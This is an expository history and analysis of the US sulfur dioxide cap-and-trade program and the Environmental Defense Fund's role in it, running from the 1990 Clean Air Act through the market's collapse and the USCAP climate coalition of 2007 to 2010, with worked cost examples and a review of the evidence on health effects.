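An owner with spare allowances can sell them or bank them for later years, but cannot use next year's allowances early. Anyone can buy allowances, and EPA explains that some individuals and groups do so as an environmental statement, since no utility can use the allowances they hold. EPA also auctions just under 3% of the allowances each March, because Congress wanted new plants to be able to buy allowances even if established utilities hoarded theirs.

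Owners must hold enough allowances by March 1 to cover the previous year's emissions. EPA then deducts one allowance for every ton emitted. An owner without enough pays an automatic penalty, which Congress set at $2,000 a ton, far above the $300 to $400 that forecasters expected an allowance to cost. The owner also gives up allowances from the following year to cover the shortage, so paying the penalty does not excuse the extra emissions.

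### An example with two plants

Suppose plants A and B each emit 30,000 tons a year but receive only 20,000 allowances, so each is 10,000 short. Plant A can cut its emissions for $150 a ton, perhaps by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B is harder to clean up, so its cuts cost $500 a ton.

If a uniform rule makes each plant cut 10,000 tons, A spends $1.5 million and B spends $5 million, for a total of $6.5 million. With trading, A can instead cut 20,000 tons for $3 million and sell its 10,000 spare allowances to B, which cuts nothing. The two plants emit 40,000 tons between them in either case, but the cleanup now costs less than half as much. If they trade at $300 an allowance, both come out ahead:

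| | Cost under a uniform rule | Cost with trading | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | $1.5 million | $3.0 million for cleanup, less $3.0 million from sales | $1.5 million |
| Plant B | $5.0 million | $3.0 million for allowances | $2.0 million |
| Both | $6.5 million | $3.0 million | $3.5 million |

Any price between $150 and $500 would leave both plants better off. The price only determines how they split the $3.5 million. At $200, A would save $0.5 million and B would save $3 million. EPA (2016) explains the program with a similar pair of units, one of which cuts 5,000 tons more than it has to and can sell the surplus to the other.

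At a real plant, the cost of cutting another ton usually rises as the plant gets cleaner, so A would stop once the next ton cost more than an allowance, and B would make any cuts that cost less than one. The savings also depend on how much the plants' costs differ. If both could cut emissions for $300 a ton, trading would save nothing.

A drawback is that all the cleanup in this example happens at A, so people who live downwind of B get no benefit from it. The rest of the Clean Air Act gives them some protection. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* explains that a plant may not break the federal or state limits that protect public health, however many allowances it holds.

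### The deadlock of the 1980s

Congress began regulating sulfur dioxide with the Clean Air Act of 1970, which made industry clean up the air near its plants. Many power companies responded by building taller smokestacks, which spread the pollution over a wider area. In 1977 Congress required all new plants, including those that burned low-sulfur coal, to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*, by McCauley, Barron and Coleman, traces this rule to an alliance between environmentalists and legislators from states that mined high-sulfur coal. Once a plant had a scrubber, its owner had much less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. The rule also gave utilities a reason to keep their old plants running, since it covered only new ones.

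Members of Congress introduced more than 70 acid rain bills before 1989, and none passed. President Reagan opposed new controls. Robert Byrd, the Senate Democratic leader, came from West Virginia, which mined high-sulfur coal. The damage was greatest in the Northeast and Canada, but much of the cost of preventing it would fall on the Midwest.

Coal regions were also in conflict. Requiring scrubbers everywhere would be expensive, but it would protect mining jobs in Appalachia and the Midwest. Letting plants switch to low-sulfur coal would cost less but eliminate many of those jobs. A consultant for EPA later estimated that trading would eliminate between 7,000 and 20,000 jobs in northern Appalachia by 2010. Cap and trade let plant owners choose their method, but everyone involved could guess that many would choose western coal. Robert Grady, who negotiated for the White House, described a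 new coalition of western states, low-sulfur coal producers, northeastern states and people who wanted less intrusive regulation.

By the end of 1988 the politics had changed. George H. W. Bush had promised during his campaign to cut sulfur dioxide by "millions of tons," after environmentalists and reporters had pressed both candidates about acid rain wherever they went. In November Senate Democrats elected George Mitchell of Maine, a state that acid rain had hit hard, to replace Byrd as majority leader. With both men in office, Congress would probably have passed some acid rain law even without EDF. EDF's influence is easier to see in the kind of law Congress passed.

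### Project 88

In May 1988 Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, met in New York with their wives and David Roe of EDF. They decided to prepare environmental proposals for the two presidential candidates and called the effort Project 88. It was bipartisan but hardly independent of EDF. Both wives sat on EDF's board, and the project's director, Robert Stavins, had been an EDF economist. Daniel Dudek, EDF's chief economist, wrote one of the background papers.

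The project's theme was that economic incentives could achieve environmental goals at lower cost. For acid rain, it proposed tradable permits. Twenty years earlier, in 1968, the Canadian economist John Dales had suggested that a regional board cap the pollution entering Lake Ontario and divide the allowed amount into rights that polluters could buy and sell. According to the National Academies' history, Dudek taught Dales's work at the University of Massachusetts and took the approach with him to EDF.

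Heinz took some political risk, because the report encouraged a shift away from the high-sulfur coal that his state produced. The report had little effect on the campaign debate but became useful after the election. Roger Porter, who led the White House team on clean air, told McCauley and colleagues that he recommended it to Democrats who distrusted anything from the administration. The backing of a respected senator from each party gave them some cover for supporting the idea. Another White House lawyer remembered taking a copy to his meetings with EPA officials, some of whom had already decided which equipment they wanted on which plants.

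This account may somewhat overstate the project's importance. McCauley and colleagues wrote their case study in partnership with two Heinz family philanthropies and relied heavily on interviews with participants. Stavins co-wrote the other detailed history, the 2012 article by Chan and colleagues.

### EDF's insistence on a cap

In 1986, C. Boyden Gray, then a lawyer for Vice President Bush, called Krupp on the day Krupp's *Wall Street Journal* essay appeared and invited him to lunch. After the 1988 election, Krupp called Gray, who was about to become White House counsel, and suggested emissions trading as a way for Bush to keep his promise. Gray put EDF's staff to work on draft legislation before Reagan had left office. Dudek and Joseph Goffman, an EDF lawyer, met with Gray often, and according to the National Academies' history, Dudek wrote part of the final law.

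The White House's first draft, however, had no cap. According to Smithsonian magazine, it limited only the rate of emissions, and only at the dirtiest plants, so total pollution could have grown as plants burned more coal. EDF said it would not support a bill without a cap. It wanted one for economic as well as environmental reasons, since nobody would pay much for an allowance unless the supply was limited. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, was furious and said a cap would shut down the economy, but Bush accepted the cap.

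Elliott remembers a similar dispute, in which industry wanted a "soft cap" and EDF threatened to withdraw its support. He thinks the cap might have been weaker without EDF. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate EDF's role in the dispute, since he is otherwise skeptical of its reputation as the program's designer. He writes that EDF did not invent the idea and that EPA made a "conscious political decision" to let it have the credit.

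The threat worked because the White House needed an environmental group on its side. Chan and colleagues report that several former Bush officials said at a 2011 workshop that Congress would not have passed the trading program without the credibility EDF gave it. Krupp was at the workshop, which may have led the officials to overstate EDF's role, but the claim is plausible because most other environmental groups opposed trading, and a Republican plan with no environmental support would have looked like a favor to industry. Krupp used much the same leverage in 1990, when he refused to endorse McDonald's plan to recycle its foam boxes.

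EDF deserves less credit for the size of the cut. Environmental groups had for years demanded a cut of 10 million tons, and Canada wanted a similar one. Bush's advisers recommended 8 million. He chose 10 million, either to improve relations with Canada or, as some participants told Smithsonian magazine, because a double-digit number sounded better.

Trading made the larger cut easier to accept. In March 1989 consultants to EPA estimated that a 9-million-ton cut would cost utilities $6 billion to $7 billion a year under conventional regulation, but $3.3 billion with even very limited trading. Chan and colleagues doubt that Bush would have endorsed 10 million tons without trading.

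### What utilities and coal states obtained

The free allowances were the largest concession to utilities, worth a total of about $2 billion a year by McCauley and colleagues' estimate. The government could have auctioned the allowances and kept the money, but utilities already faced large cleanup costs, and the administration and Congress thought it politically impossible to make them pay for their remaining emissions as well. Chan and colleagues note that consumer advocates, economists and environmental groups put little pressure on Congress to consider an auction.

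Members of Congress then competed for larger shares. Plants that were already very clean received allowances based on 120% of their actual emission rates. Utilities in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 allowances a year throughout Phase I. At the expected price of $300 to $400, these would have been worth $60 million to $80 million a year.

The two-plant example shows why this bargaining did less harm than one might expect. Suppose Congress moves 5,000 allowances from A to B. B now needs to buy only 5,000, and A has only 5,000 to sell. A makes the same cuts, total emissions are still 40,000 tons and the cleanup still costs $3 million. At $300 an allowance, the change just makes B $1.5 million richer and A $1.5 million poorer. Congress could therefore use allowances to win votes without weakening the program, as long as it took them from other plants.

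If Congress gave B 5,000 new allowances instead, total emissions could rise by 5,000 tons. Goffman, who had moved from EDF to the staff of the Senate environment committee, helped add a safeguard against this. If the basic Phase II allocations exceeded the limit, EPA had to reduce them all in proportion. They exceeded it by about 10%. The safeguard did not cover the temporary Phase II bonuses, which the law allowed on top of the limit.

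High-sulfur coal states also obtained bonus allowances for plants that installed scrubbers, which let the plants keep burning local coal. Unlike ordinary free allowances, these bonuses depended on how a plant cut its pollution, so they could lead an owner to choose a scrubber when switching to cleaner coal would have been cheaper.

Miners did less well than plant owners. Byrd proposed that miners who lost their jobs receive half their pay and benefits for three years, at an estimated cost of half a billion dollars. Bush let Senate leaders know he would not sign a bill with this provision, and the Senate narrowly rejected it. The House passed its version of the whole bill by 401 to 21, and the Senate passed its own by 89 to 11. Bush signed the final law on November 15, 1990.

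### The objection to a right to pollute

Many environmentalists thought it was wrong to sell permission to pollute. At a lunch during the debate, the chair of the Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest environmental groups, called creating a right to pollute "immoral." Heinz replied that companies had always had that right and "now we're going to charge them for it."

Heinz's reply was witty but only partly true, since the law gave most allowances away. A plant paid cash only for emissions above its free allocation. Using a free allowance also had a cost, because the plant could have sold it, but this is a subtler idea than charging polluters. Wirth gave a better answer when he said that nobody was proposing to eliminate pollution, so the political decision was how much to allow and where. Conventional rules also allow some pollution without charging for it.

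Trading does, however, turn a permission to pollute into an asset with a market price, and in 1990 Congress gave most of these assets to the companies that had caused the damage. Trading also lets the owner of plant B comply with the law by buying permissions instead of cutting the plant's emissions. Someone who thinks each company has a duty to clean up its own pollution can object to this even if they accept that total emissions fall by the same amount. The economic case for trading does not really answer this objection, because it concerns the total and the cost of reaching it.

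Other critics worried that trading would create loopholes. Better monitoring could address this worry, though not the moral objection. The Natural Resources Defense Council opposed the program throughout the legislative process. Afterwards, according to Elliott, EPA put one of the council's lawyers, David Hawkins, in charge of an advisory subcommittee on monitoring. He and a former utility executive who knew the industry's tricks looked for ways to cheat and closed them off. Hawkins and the council gradually came to support cap and trade.

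EPA head William Reilly was disappointed that the Clean Air Coalition called the bill weak even though it contained the 10-million-ton cut its members had long wanted. Most environmental groups eventually accepted the acid rain provisions because of that cut and the cap.

### How this differed from the McDonald's partnership

EDF sought change through access in both cases, to the company at McDonald's and to government for the acid rain program. At McDonald's, it needed the company's consent for every change. The acid rain program needed the support of the president and a majority in Congress, but not the consent of any particular utility. Under the statute as published by GovInfo, every covered plant's permit must prohibit emitting more sulfur dioxide than the plant's allowances cover. McDonald's, by contrast, faced no penalty when it missed its target for reducing garbage.

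A law also needs much more political support than a partnership. EDF could start work with McDonald's once a few executives agreed, but the acid rain program required a president who had made a campaign promise, a sympathetic majority leader and a divided industry. As with the foam boxes, other groups had spent years building demand for action before EDF helped negotiate the terms. Congress considered a similar program for greenhouse gases in 2009 but did not enact it.

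The public had a larger part in the acid rain program than in the McDonald's talks, but still a limited one. White House officials and senators negotiated much of the Clean Air Act bill in private, often late at night, and neither house voted separately on who should get the allowances. But voters could hold members of Congress responsible for passing the law. The law listed the basic Phase I allocations, and EPA has published information on allowances and trades, so outsiders could see much of what each company had received and whether it was complying.

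## What the acid rain program achieved and how much trading contributed

Admirers of the acid rain program often cite it as proof that emissions trading works. That argument combines three claims: that emissions fell, that the cap made them fall, and that trading made the cleanup cheaper. Each needs its own evidence, because emissions can fall for reasons unrelated to a cap, and a cap can reduce emissions even if nobody trades.

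### The fall in emissions

Sulfur dioxide emissions from American power plants fell 36%, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, according to Chan and colleagues. Coal plants generated 25% more electricity in 2004 than in 1990, so emissions per unit of electricity fell by nearly half. In 2007 emissions reached the program's long-term goal of 8.95 million tons, three years before the cap fell to that level.

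Plants made many of these cuts before they had to. *From Obstacle to Opportunity* (Aulisi, Dudek and colleagues, 2000), EDF's assessment of Phase I, calculated that from 1995 to 1999 plants emitted 7.3 million tons, or 22%, less than their basic allowances permitted. With bonus allowances included, emissions were 30% below the legal limit, and owners had 11.6 million allowances left over. Every covered plant complied with the law.

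Many of the reductions that EDF called "extra" were only early. National emissions exceeded the annual cap in the first years of Phase II because plants were using allowances they had banked. Early cuts still have value because people breathe cleaner air sooner and lakes can begin to recover sooner.

The rain also became less acidic. Maps on Penn State's course page *Acid Rain* show heavy sulfate deposition over the Ohio Valley from 1989 to 1991 and low levels across the country from 2020 to 2022.

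### Railroads and western coal

Emissions were falling before the program started. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that emissions from the units the program later covered fell from 1985 to 1993, mainly because of coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana. This coal contains less sulfur than coal from the other two major American deposits and costs less to mine. But most coal plants are along or east of the Mississippi, so the price they paid for it depended heavily on freight costs.

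Congress relaxed federal control of railroad freight rates in 1976 and again in 1980, and the average rate for shipping Powder River coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Utilities also found inexpensive ways to burn Powder River coal in boilers built for eastern coal. Some utilities would have saved money by switching to it even without an acid rain law.

The cap gave other owners a reason to switch to lower-sulfur coal. In Phase I, 52% of the 263 original units relied mainly on changing or blending their coal, and they accounted for 59% of the reductions. About 10% installed scrubbers, which accounted for 28% of the reductions. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that railroad deregulation caused about one-third of the early reductions and the program caused two-thirds. Stavins had directed Project 88, so he had little reason to understate the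 program's share.

The program contributed less to later reductions. Emissions fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010, far below the cap, in response to a stricter rule EPA issued in 2005.

### The effects on health

Congress wanted the program to protect lakes and forests, but most of the benefit came from people living longer. Sulfur dioxide forms fine particles that penetrate deep into the lungs, and much of the evidence that these particles kill people appeared only after 1990. Chan and colleagues put the health benefits at about $50 billion a year by 2010, compared with costs of about $0.5 billion.

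That cost figure is at the low end. The same article gives estimates of $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion, and Sanders, Barreca and Neidell (2016), in *Power Plant Emissions and Adult Mortality*, put the cost at around $3 billion. But even if economists had overestimated the health benefits tenfold, the remaining $5 billion a year would exceed the highest of these costs.

The case for the program looks much weaker if one counts only the benefits Congress had in mind, which were the gains to ecosystems. Schmalensee and Stavins value these at about $0.5 billion a year, probably less than the program cost, although they mention one study that found larger gains. Lakes and forests have recovered more slowly than people expected. Schmalensee and Stavins still think the government was right to adopt the program, but not for the reason it had at the time.

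Most estimates of the health benefits combine the fall in pollution with existing research on how deadly it is. Barreca, Neidell and Sanders (2017), in *Long-Run Pollution Exposure and Adult Mortality*, looked for the effect in death records instead. Phase I initially covered only the 110 dirtiest plants, so they compared death rates from 1990 to 2005 in counties within 100 miles of those plants with rates in similar counties farther away. Among people aged 35 to 64, death rates followed the same trend in both groups until 1995, then fell faster near the regulated plants. By 2005, they were 5% lower there than they would otherwise have been.

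The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Long-Run Effects of Pollution Exposure on Mortality* (2017) translates this into 7,300 fewer deaths in that age group in 2005. It also reports about 1,800 fewer infant deaths and 26,000 fewer deaths among people 65 and older.

Rail freight rates had already been falling for more than a decade when the program began, so cheap coal does not easily explain why death rates diverged just then. Barreca and colleagues also found no significant effect on employment or on where people chose to live, either of which could have changed death rates even if air quality had not changed.

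Their exact figure is less certain. They lacked the data to track fine particles directly and inferred the particles' role partly from a large fall in cardiovascular deaths. Distance is also a crude measure of exposure, since the pollution can travel hundreds of miles. The comparison counties probably got somewhat cleaner air too, which would make the estimate too low. In an earlier draft, *Long Run Effects of Pollution*, Barreca, Neidell and Sanders found a reduction of 2.5% to 3.8%.

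The published version, *Long-run pollution exposure and mortality* (Sanders, Neidell and Barreca, 2021), used a different method, based on when plants installed sulfur controls and a model of how pollution travels through the atmosphere. It again found that the reduction in deaths started small and grew steadily. Because both methods produced this pattern, it deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

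None of this research tests the effect of trading, because cutting a ton of pollution brings people downwind the same benefit whether a plant's owner does it to sell an allowance or to obey a uniform rule. The benefits were also so large that a conventional law costing several times as much would still have been worth passing.

### How much money trading saved

In 1990 EPA estimated that the program would cost $6.1 billion a year. By 1998 Resources for the Future, an independent think tank, put the cost at $1.1 billion, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry organization, put it at $1.7 billion. The estimates differ mostly because EPA misjudged the price of coal and the progress of technology. The difference doesn't show how much trading saved, because EPA's estimate already assumed that plants would trade.

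EDF made a similar comparison before the Kyoto climate negotiations. Its press release *Acid Rain Cuts Hold Important, Affordable Lessons For Global Warming* (1997), on EDF's first assessment of the program, reported that emissions had fallen about a third more than the law required. It compared predicted costs of $350 to $1,000 a ton with allowance prices of $62 to $170. It credited the program's market-based design and did not mention railroads.

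Measuring the saving from trading requires comparing the program with another policy that would have cut emissions by the same amount. The two plants in the earlier example show how much the choice of policy matters. Plant A could cut emissions for $150 a ton and plant B for $500, so trading lowered the cost of removing 20,000 tons from $6.5 million to $3 million.

Now suppose cheap western coal lets B cut emissions for $200 a ton. If a uniform rule lets each plant choose its method, the cleanup costs only $3.5 million without trading. If the law instead makes both plants use scrubbers that cost $500 a ton, it costs $10 million:

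| Alternative to trading | Cost of the alternative | Cost with trading | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule, before B can get cheap coal | $6.5 million | $3.0 million | 54% |
| Uniform rule, after B can get cheap coal | $3.5 million | $3.0 million | 14% |
| Scrubbers at both plants | $10.0 million | $3.0 million | 70% |

Published estimates of the savings also vary widely, from 15% to 90% in the research that Chan and colleagues summarize, depending on the alternative used for comparison and the years studied.

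Economists disagree about how much of the savings came from trading. Some argue that the estimates are too high because cheap coal would also have lowered the cost of a conventional law. Schmalensee and Stavins call this argument valid, but reply that a law requiring scrubbers at every plant might have kept owners from benefiting from the cheap coal.

Their reply depends on what Congress would otherwise have done. A scrubber requirement was a realistic alternative, since Congress had already imposed one on new plants. But Congress could also have limited each plant's emissions and let its owner decide how to comply, in which case owners could have switched to western coal without a market in allowances. Much of what people credit to trading may come from this freedom to choose a method, and the part that requires a market is probably smaller.

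The market also took time to work well. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that compliance cost $280 million (51%) more than the theoretical minimum in 1995 and $339 million (59%) more in 1996. The bonus for scrubbers was one cause. Owners also lacked information about the cost of cutting emissions, and some did not know whether state regulators would let them charge customers for purchased allowances. So the owner of a plant like B might spend $500 to cut emissions that a $300 allowance would have covered.

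The number of private transfers more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1999, according to Aulisi and colleagues, though most were between units of the same company. These transfers can still save money, because a company that owned both A and B could do all its cleanup at A without dealing with an outside buyer. Unrelated parties had also traded 20.3 million allowances by March 1998.

### Where the pollution went

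Trading can save money and still do harm if it moves emissions to a place where they do more damage. Suppose cuts have their original costs of $150 a ton at plant A and $500 at plant B, and a ton of sulfur dioxide does $2,000 of damage near plant B, where many people live, but only $1,000 near plant A. Under a uniform rule, each plant cuts 10,000 tons, which prevents $30 million of damage. With trading, A makes all 20,000 tons of cuts, which prevents only $20 million. Trading saves the plants $3.5 million but adds $10 million of harm.

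If more people lived near A, trading would prevent an extra $10 million of harm instead. The result depends on whether the plants that can cut emissions most cheaply also do the most damage per ton.

Congress mostly set this question aside. Aulisi and colleagues explain that wind spreads sulfur dioxide over a wide area and that its environmental effect depends largely on the total accumulation of acid, so Congress concentrated on total emissions. This reasoning applies better to lakes and forests than to human health, because when most of the damage comes from people breathing particles, the number of people living downwind matters.

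Schmalensee and Stavins, citing earlier studies, conclude that trading did not create significant "hot spots," places with unacceptably high concentrations of pollution. Many of the largest cuts beyond the basic requirements took place in high-emitting states such as Ohio, Indiana and Pennsylvania. Among the 24 states with Phase I plants, plants emitted more than their basic allowances covered in only two, Illinois and Kentucky, and the excess was small. Chan and colleagues suggest that local air quality rules helped to prevent hot spots.

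But the absence of hot spots is a fairly weak test, because B's neighbors can miss out on the improvement a uniform rule would have brought even if their air gets no worse.

One remedy is to make an allowance worth less where pollution does more damage. Suppose B has to buy two of A's allowances to cover each ton above its limit. A could cut 20,000 tons and B 5,000, at a cost of $5.5 million. This prevents the same $30 million of damage as the uniform rule and costs $1 million less. Plant owners save less than they would if allowances traded one for one, but the saving does not come at the expense of people living near B. Schmalensee and Stavins cite work by Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn suggesting that exchange rates based on damage could have improved on the program's single price.

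Critics also feared that trading would leave poor and minority communities with more than their share of the pollution. Chan and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Ronald Shadbegian, Wayne Gray and Cynthia Morgan, which found that low-income groups received slightly smaller benefits than people with higher incomes. Minority groups received significantly greater benefits relative to cost than the average population, probably because many of them live in cities, where cleaner air protects more people. This is good evidence that minorities benefited from the program as a whole, but not that trading helped them, since a uniform rule might have brought larger benefits to the same neighborhoods.

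### Too little, too slowly

Another complaint was that the law required too little of polluters. In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, Moore (2004), a Republican lawyer on the staff of the Senate environment committee until 1989, argued that many people had praised the program but few had examined whether it achieved its objectives. He opened the article with a 1995 statement by Edmund Muskie, the former senator who wrote the Clean Air Act. Muskie complained that he had been hearing since 1970 that people who breathe should bear the cost of pollution so that polluters can avoid the cost of controlling it.

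Moore also denied that the cap was 10 million tons below 1980 emissions, and the figures give him some support. Power plants emitted about 17.5 million tons in 1980, so a cap of 8.95 million required them to cut about 8.5 million. The law's goal of 10 million tons covered emissions from all sources, so the rest of the cuts had to come from sources other than power plants.

EDF conceded part of the complaint. Aulisi and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the battle against acid rain was "far from over" and that plants would probably have to cut both sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides further. The law did not cap nitrogen oxides as it did sulfur dioxide. Aulisi and colleagues still argued that trading had made the program stronger and faster than any likely alternative. They wrote that the promise of lower costs persuaded the White House to propose a cut of 10 million tons instead of 8 million,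 and that banking then led plants to cut emissions ahead of schedule.

The first part of this answer is plausible, but it understates how strict some of the earlier proposals were. George Mitchell had introduced a bill that, according to Chan and colleagues, was consistent with a cut of 10 million tons. That bill did not pass, however, and a stricter target reduces emissions only if Congress enacts it.

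The health research suggests that the critics were right that the cap should have been tighter. If cutting 10 million tons produced $50 billion of benefits, each ton cut was worth about $5,000 on average, while an allowance cost $200 or less through 2003. The next ton might have been worth less than the average, but the gap is so large that the benefits of a much tighter cap would almost certainly have exceeded its costs. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, a study that combined health records with estimates of exposure to coal-plant pollution, linked fine particles from American coal plants to 460,000 extra deaths over two decades. That figure covers all the harm from these plants in the period and doesn't isolate the program's effect, but it suggests how much harm continued under the cap.

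Nobody in the White House or Congress knew most of this in 1990, and a conventional law written that year might have been just as weak. Congress made a more avoidable mistake by fixing the cap in the statute and giving EPA no authority to lower it if the evidence changed.

### The collapse of the market

By the late 1990s it was widely understood that protecting health would require deeper cuts. President George W. Bush proposed a much lower cap in 2002, but his bill, the Clear Skies Act, died in committee in March 2005. Two months later EPA tried to get a similar result through regulation. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule made plants in certain states surrender three allowances instead of one for each ton they emitted, which in effect lowered the cap by two-thirds.

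Owners could save their allowances for use under the new rule, so allowances became more valuable. The average spot price at EPA's auction rose from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and the market price later passed $1,200. Hurricanes that damaged refineries and gas facilities, and track failures that interrupted deliveries of western coal, also helped raise the price. The price then fell almost as quickly when EPA said it would re-examine the rule and traders began to expect lawsuits.

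North Carolina, other states and some utilities sued in 2006. The states relied on a part of the Clean Air Act that requires each state to prevent emissions that interfere with another state's air quality. Under national trading, a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances from a distant plant and keep polluting. The states' complaint was much like the one from people living near plant B.

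On July 11, 2008, a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The court later let the rule remain in force while EPA wrote a replacement, which it finished in 2011. The new rule gave each state its own limit and allowed little trading across state lines, so national allowances were of little use for meeting it. At EPA's 2012 auction, an allowance for immediate use sold for 56 cents, and one that a plant could not use for seven years sold for 12 cents.

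The collapse hurt some owners who had cut emissions early and banked the reductions, as EDF had hoped. Aulisi and colleagues had written in 2000 that a permanent cap and a growing economy "all but guaranteed" that banked reductions would be valuable. Owners who believed this and still had large banks in 2012 could recover almost nothing of what they had spent on early cuts. Schmalensee and Stavins warn that this experience may make investors less willing to trust future pollution markets.

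Chan and colleagues suggest that Congress could have avoided some of the trouble by letting EPA adjust the cap, or by writing an adjustment rule into the law. For example, EPA could have set a minimum price for auctioned allowances. If cuts turned out to be cheap, some allowances would have gone unsold and the cap would have tightened automatically. Owners would have been less certain about the size of the cap, but they would have known in advance how it might change.

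The program still exists in law, though by 2012 Schmalensee and Stavins already described it as only nominally in place. Its cap no longer limits emissions in practice. National Geographic reports that American sulfur dioxide emissions fell by 92% between 1990 and 2023. A 92% cut from even the higher 1980 total of 25.9 million tons would leave about 2 million tons from all sources, less than a quarter of what the cap allows power plants alone. Allowances that sell for pennies give plant owners almost no reason to cut emissions, so stricter rules and the closing of coal plants probably explain most of the decline since 2012.

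## The climate coalition with large companies, 2007 to 2010

By the mid-2000s, many environmental groups that had once distrusted emissions trading wanted to use it against climate change, with the acid rain program as their model. EDF had also worked with enough companies to believe that some would help. Through the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), large companies and environmental groups would agree on a cap-and-trade plan for greenhouse gases and then press Congress to enact it.

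Ten companies launched USCAP on January 22, 2007, with EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the Pew Center on Global Climate Change and the World Resources Institute. The companies included BP America, Caterpillar, Duke Energy and General Electric, according to NRDC's *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action on Global Climate Change* (2007). The political scientist Theda Skocpol reports in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that major members paid $100,000 a year and that their chief executives took part in long negotiations.

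Environmentalists expected the companies to bring Republican votes, which they needed because Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against almost any limit on carbon. Three earlier cap-and-trade bills had won 43, 38 and 48 votes in the Senate, where a minority can block a bill by filibuster unless 60 senators vote to end it. Supporters of the third bill, in 2008, said that at least six absent senators would have voted for it if it had come close to passing, which would have brought the total to at least 54.

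### What the companies obtained

In January 2009 USCAP, which had grown to 26 companies and five environmental groups, published *A Blueprint for Legislative Action*. It proposed cutting American emissions from their 2005 level by 14–20% by 2020, 42% by 2030 and 80% by 2050. In EDF's press release, *Breakthrough Climate Change Agreement Opens Door for Federal Action in 2009*, Krupp said "the cap is the key," as EDF had insisted in 1989.

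In return, the companies obtained a large share of free allowances. USCAP suggested giving local electricity and gas utilities about 40% of the value of all allowances and requiring them to pass that value on to their customers. Some allowances would also go to manufacturers with foreign competitors, such as steel and cement makers, and to the owners of existing power plants. USCAP wanted Congress to phase out the free allowances but set no date. It expected allowances to be worth trillions of dollars over the life of the program.

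The companies also obtained generous limits on offsets. An offset is a credit for reducing or absorbing emissions outside the cap, such as in a foreign forest. A power company could buy one instead of cutting its own emissions. USCAP proposed letting companies use 2 billion metric tons of offsets a year at first, and up to 3 billion later.

Offsets posed a greater risk to the climate than free allowances did. Giving an allowance away changes who pays, but not the cap. Offsets let companies emit more than the cap, so total emissions stay within the target only if someone else really makes a cut they would not have made anyway. American emissions in 2005 were roughly 7 billion tons, so the 2020 target required a cut of 1 billion to 1.4 billion tons. USCAP's proposal would have let companies meet that target entirely with offsets. They probably would not have found enough good ones to do so,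 but the proposal relied heavily on EPA to verify the offsets they used.

USCAP sought special help for coal plants, asking Congress to pay them for capturing their carbon dioxide and storing it underground. In return, the environmental groups got a proposal that new coal plants receive no free allowances and eventually have to meet emission limits. But the first of these limits would be delayed if Congress did not fund the payments.

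ThinkProgress's *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* called the blueprint "unilateral disarmament" if used as a starting point for negotiation. The worry was reasonable, because EDF and its partners had already compromised with industry and Congress would now treat the result as an opening offer. ThinkProgress later added a note that the climate bill, though still inadequate, was better than the post's writer had expected.

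### The House bill

Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey based their American Clean Energy and Security Act on the blueprint, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, so it would have failed if four supporters had changed sides. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it.

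This was an achievement for USCAP, and *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from the research group emLab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls it the only American climate bill that had passed either house of Congress by then. But the vote showed that the companies had won over few Republicans, whereas the acid rain program had passed the House with overwhelming support from both parties.

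### Members on both sides

ConocoPhillips joined USCAP in April 2007, and one of its senior vice presidents testified to Congress in favor of climate action in April 2009. By August, the company was using its website to urge visitors to tell their senators that they opposed the House bill, according to Grist's *ConocoPhillips undermining climate bill* (2009). The company claimed that the bill could eliminate more than two million jobs a year. It remained a member of USCAP for another six months.

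Other members belonged to trade associations that were fighting the bill. That August, Greenpeace obtained a memo in which the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, asked companies to send employees to rallies in about 20 states. The rallies were meant to pressure senators before they took up the issue. In a letter to the institute, Greenpeace's director Phil Radford (2009) named Shell, BP America, ConocoPhillips, General Electric and Siemens as members of both the institute and the climate coalition. Membership doesn't prove that all five supported the rallies, and Shell said it would not support them. But a company in both groups could help write the coalition's blueprint while its dues helped fund opposition to the bill.

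Caterpillar's chief executive, Jim Owens, acknowledged at a 2009 shareholder meeting that he opposed Waxman-Markey because it could harm his business, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group that had been pressing Caterpillar to leave USCAP. The group was hostile to the coalition, so its account may be biased.

On February 16, 2010, BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their memberships. ConocoPhillips (2010) said that it still supported a mandatory federal law but that the House bill and the Senate proposals treated transportation unfairly. BP's spokesman complained in AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010) that concessions to coal would hold down demand for natural gas, which BP also sold.

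The oil companies had a point. USCAP had recommended that the rise in fuel prices be roughly in proportion to the rise in electricity and gas bills. The House bill gave refiners only 2% of the allowances, which the industry said would cover about half the emissions from refining, according to Power Magazine's *Three Firms Quit USCAP*. Refiners would also need allowances for the carbon in the fuel they sold, but that obligation was in the blueprint, which ConocoPhillips and BP had both accepted.

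Skocpol sees a basic weakness in this arrangement. A company could negotiate the best possible terms inside USCAP and let its trade association attack the bill outside. EDF and NRDC could not push publicly for a tougher bill than the one they had agreed to without breaking up the coalition, and Krupp had built his career on the idea that such coalitions work. Skocpol argues that the environmental groups therefore kept making concessions on free allowances and offsets.

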